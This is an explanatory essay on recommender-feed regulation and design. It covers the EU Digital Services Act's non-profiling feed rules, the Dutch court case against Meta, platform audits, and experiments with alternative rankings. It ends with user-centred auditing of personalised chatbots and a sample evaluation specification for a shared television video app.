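Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations. If a platform offers several versions of its feed, it must let users switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach. Article 38 goes further, requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal paper, argues that this requirement also covers advertisements. The law does not require the version without profiling to be the default.

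According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Facebook and Instagram had a chronological feed, but it was not prominent, and the apps returned to the feed based on profiling after the user closed them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court gave Meta two weeks to make a user's choice of feed permanent or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026).

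An appeal court upheld the ruling on 10 March (Reuters, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, 2026). It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*.

The order covers only the Netherlands, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* that Meta left its apps unchanged in the rest of the EU. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two investigations into Meta on 5 May 2026 because it was concerned that manipulative design may stop people choosing a feed without profiling (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). The regulator can fine a company up to 6% of its turnover.

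The European Commission has concentrated on other parts of the law. Its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, concerned matters such as the misleading design of blue checkmarks (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). But its case against the online shop Shein does cover the duty to offer recommendations without profiling, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #8*.

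The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly independent audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on four platforms, published in 2024. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram concluded that the choice of feed was "directly and easily accessible". A year later, the Dutch court ordered Meta to change how that choice worked. The auditors had checked mainly that the option existed, though the apps may have changed in between.

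YouTube's auditors reported that changing the settings influenced recommendations, but did not say by how much. TikTok's auditors said they could not get enough evidence to judge this for the whole period, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues point out that platforms did better when their auditors made confident claims without publishing the evidence. They recommend testing with simulated users, much as Kaplan and colleagues did.

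Even when it works, a feed without profiling removes useful recommendations along with unwanted ones. A viewer who wants fewer boat reels also loses the recommendations that led her to an opera. As with teenagers under the Meta settlement, people who never change the setting don't benefit from it.

### Changing the ranking for everyone

Changing how a feed is ranked affects even people who never open a settings menu. One option is to rank by stated preference. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five others on Facebook, X and Reddit in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 people who used these sites on a computer, and a browser extension altered their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election, while a control group kept the normal ranking.

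Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments. One of these used software to estimate how far each item showed "bridging" qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and then subtracted points for hostile or manipulative ones:

$$\text{score} = \text{bridging} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{persuasion} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{toxicity}$$

A post with scores of 0.7 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.8 for toxicity would get 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1. A post with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 would get 0.45 and rank higher, although its bridging score is slightly lower. The other reordering used only the bridging qualities. Of the remaining three rankings, one added news from credible sources, one replaced political posts with posts likely to interest both parties, and one replaced them with posts that challenged stereotypes about each party.

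The main results combine all five. Affective polarisation means feeling warmer towards one's own party than towards the other.

| Outcome | Effect of the new rankings |
|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth between the two parties | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Trust in other people | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
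| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No significant effect |
| News knowledge | No significant effect |

The fall in polarisation is tiny for any one person, and would move somebody at the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Stray and colleagues prefer to compare the 1.5-point fall with the rise in American polarisation, which is about 0.6 points a year. On that comparison, the effect is equal to two and a half years of the rise. Both descriptions are correct, but the second matters more to a platform that could apply the change to everyone.

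The researchers found significant effects on three of their ten main outcomes, so chance could have produced some of them. But the estimated effect on polarisation had the same sign for all five rankings, and an earlier experiment on X, by Piccardi and colleagues, found that polarisation fell by 2.1 points. A platform might achieve more, because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. The effects could also grow or shrink once people who write posts adapted to the new ranking. Only 3,739 participants answered the final survey, although those who dropped out did not differ noticeably between groups.

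The extra time on X is a useful finding because it contradicts the assumption that any change to an engagement-based feed must reduce engagement. Less encouragingly, the quality of users' experiences dropped, mainly under the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, which may have shown people unpleasant content or displaced posts they valued. These two rankings are better seen as making users' feeds slightly worse for the sake of society than as giving users what they want.

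The ranking that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones looks best. It reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening people's experiences. Its advantage may be partly luck, since it is the best of five rankings.

In a second experiment, William Brady and colleagues tried to limit the influence of a small number of extreme users. They built three feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write ranking software, and randomly assigned each of 2,000 American users to one feed for eight weeks around the same election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts while promoting constructive discussion.

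Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The feed that limited extreme users showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The feeds did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

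Because the researchers ran all three feeds themselves, they knew exactly how the ranking worked, which outside researchers studying X or Facebook usually can't. But Bluesky's users lean left, and because the feed made several changes at once, the experiment can't show which one helped. Demoting frequent posters also hurts people who post a lot and harm nobody, such as a volunteer who shares flood warnings every hour. A platform could avoid some of this harm by demoting people for toxic posts rather than for posting often.

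### Deciding what is good for people

Designers can also remove content that they believe is bad for users. This seems most defensible for abuse, but a toxicity filter that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested for six weeks made users' mental health worse. The filter cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%, yet it worsened combined symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about 0.05 to 0.25. On the questionnaires that doctors use, scores rose by 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression. Symptoms were still higher in a follow-up at twelve weeks.

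Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, more than any other possible cause the researchers measured. Symptoms worsened by 0.19 standard deviations among Democrats and 0.16 among Republicans, but only 0.03 among independents. Most of the hidden political posts that clearly favoured one party favoured the user's own party.

The experiment is good evidence against imposing such a filter on people, but weaker evidence against filters that people choose for themselves. Participants could not choose whether the filter was on. The recruitment advertisements offered a better social media experience without mentioning toxicity, and the extension usually closed the gaps left by filtered content, so nothing seemed to be missing. Someone who switches on a filter knows why they see less from a quarrelsome friend, and can switch it off.

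Hiding posts completely may also be the wrong way to reduce toxicity. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which shared much of its technology with this experiment, found no overall effect on well-being, and one of its rankings moved toxic posts down without removing them. The two studies used different questionnaires, so a direct comparison of hiding and demoting would be worthwhile. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them. They also suggest treating posts by friends more leniently than posts by influencers and institutions, but they tested neither idea.

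The experiment measured harm to readers, not to the people toxic posts attack. The paper cites strong evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes offline. A platform may therefore be right to remove a call to attack a minority even if its average reader would feel slightly better if the post stayed up. The reader's interests should count for much more when the post is an insult between two friends who enjoy arguing.

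The sample also limits how far the result applies. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled finished the survey and used the extension enough to be included, though the groups lost people at similar rates, so dropout probably didn't create the effect. All of those included browsed on computers, and people who mainly use their phones might react differently.

### Asking the people affected

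A chatbot update might make 950 users better off by 1 point each and 50 users worse off by 10 points each. The average user would gain 0.45 points, so the update would pass a test based on the average. Testing the benefit by group, as developers can with clinical models, would reveal the problem if those 50 people shared an age band or a first language, but could miss it if they had nothing in common that the developer had recorded.

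*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that auditors should look for harm in people's real conversations. Many current audits send invented prompts to a chatbot that has no memory of earlier conversations, then compare its answers across groups. In Cha's view, auditors who do this assume that they can define harm without watching real use, that members of a group agree about what harms them, and that those members' views stay the same.

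Food recommendations show how all three assumptions can fail. If a chatbot learns where a user's family comes from and keeps suggesting dishes from that country, one user may be delighted while another with the same background feels stereotyped. After a few months of only those dishes, the first user may feel stereotyped too. An auditor who asked for dinner ideas from a new account would see a good recipe and miss the problem.

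Cha proposes letting users mark a reply as harmful during the conversation and explain why if they wish. The mark would shape later replies to that person but would not count as proof that the reply was wrong for everybody. Users could also read descriptions of harm written by others with similar experiences, then adopt, change or reject them. They could revise their answers later or refuse personalisation altogether.

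This could put most of the work on the people the system already serves worst. If a chatbot's default style bothers a typical user once in a hundred replies and a user from a minority once in ten, then after 200 replies the first has two problems to report and the second has twenty. Explaining them may also mean disclosing a religion, a disability or a low income, which people who like the defaults never have to mention. Cha warns that some users would have to do more work and give up more privacy than others, and argues that nobody's safety should depend on doing so. Sharing descriptions of harm would spare people from writing every explanation themselves, but they would still have to trust the company with their reactions.

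Cha's paper makes an argument and does not test a working system. It deliberately concentrates on harms that people can recognise and report, which leaves out some of the most important ones. A user can't report a good suggestion that the chatbot never made, and a man can't complain about a job advertisement he never saw. Third parties are usually not in the conversation. Reports would also come mostly from people willing to complain, and Cha acknowledges that some people could misuse the reports.

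A company could reduce these problems by paying a random sample of users to review their own conversations, then running experiments to investigate what the users report. Payment would make the labour fairer but do little to protect privacy. The reviews would be most useful for discovering kinds of harm the company had not thought to measure, since a few reports can't show how common a harm is.

### A specification for one video app

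The company behind the television app that the two parents, their daughter and her grandfather share could write down whom the adult feed is for before training the system, and choose a test for each part. One version might look like this:

| Part | Decision | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Adults at home, alone or together, including those with unusual tastes | Ask a random sample of viewers who is watching and compare the answer with the profile in use |
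| Excluded users | Children under 13, who get a separate section without engagement ranking | In volunteer households, count how often a child ends up with the adult feed |
| Third parties | Children who can see the screen; people whom videos attack | Ask parents about unsuitable videos; pay people from the groups attacked to review a random sample |
| Welfare measure | Whether viewers are glad the next day that they watched | Randomly assign adults to the personalised feed or a popularity list and compare their answers |
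| User controls | "Never show me this" and a feed without profiling, both easy to find and permanent | Use simulated accounts to check that each choice lasts after the app closes and after viewing changes |

The profile test matters because a good answer from the wrong person would mislead the company. If the app doesn't know who is watching, it can show a mixed list and leave everyone's history unchanged. It should also stop counting viewing time after about an hour without anyone touching the remote, and ask whether anyone is still there. Volunteers could record when they fell asleep, to show how much of the grandfather's history comes from films he slept through.

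For the next-day survey, the company could borrow two questions from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge: whether people had learned something useful, and whether anything had affected them negatively. Every few months, it could add the WHO-5, a short well-being questionnaire. One of its five items covers how often people woke up feeling fresh and rested, which is relevant to an app that plays until midnight. General well-being depends on much besides television, so the next-day answers should be the main measure. The app would still record viewing time but would not try to maximise it.

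The size of the test depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, a simple comparison needs roughly this many people in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect as large as the toxicity filter's, 0.15, requires about 700 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.03, about the size of the fall in polarisation, requires nearly 18,000 in each. Surveying the same people before and after can reduce these numbers.

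The company could also release a version only if the results for every important group ruled out a loss of more than 0.1 standard deviations compared with the popularity list. This takes about 1,600 people with each feed in each group, or about 12,800 people for four groups, such as older viewers, Welsh-speaking households, people on shared accounts and people with unusual tastes. A large service could manage this easily, but a small one might have to test fewer groups or accept more uncertainty. It could give a group the popularity list by default until it had evidence that personalisation helped.

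To protect third parties, the app also needs a fixed limit on incitement to violence. The company would have to set that limit and let people appeal, because reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether a video attacks a group or reports on an attack.

Some conflicts within the household will remain. The grandfather may want to watch a war documentary at seven o'clock, while his granddaughter is still in the room, and her parents may not want her to see it. Both wishes are reasonable. The app could hide violent videos from the shared screen until eight and offer them on his phone. Her parents could change the hour, and he could see why the documentary was hidden.
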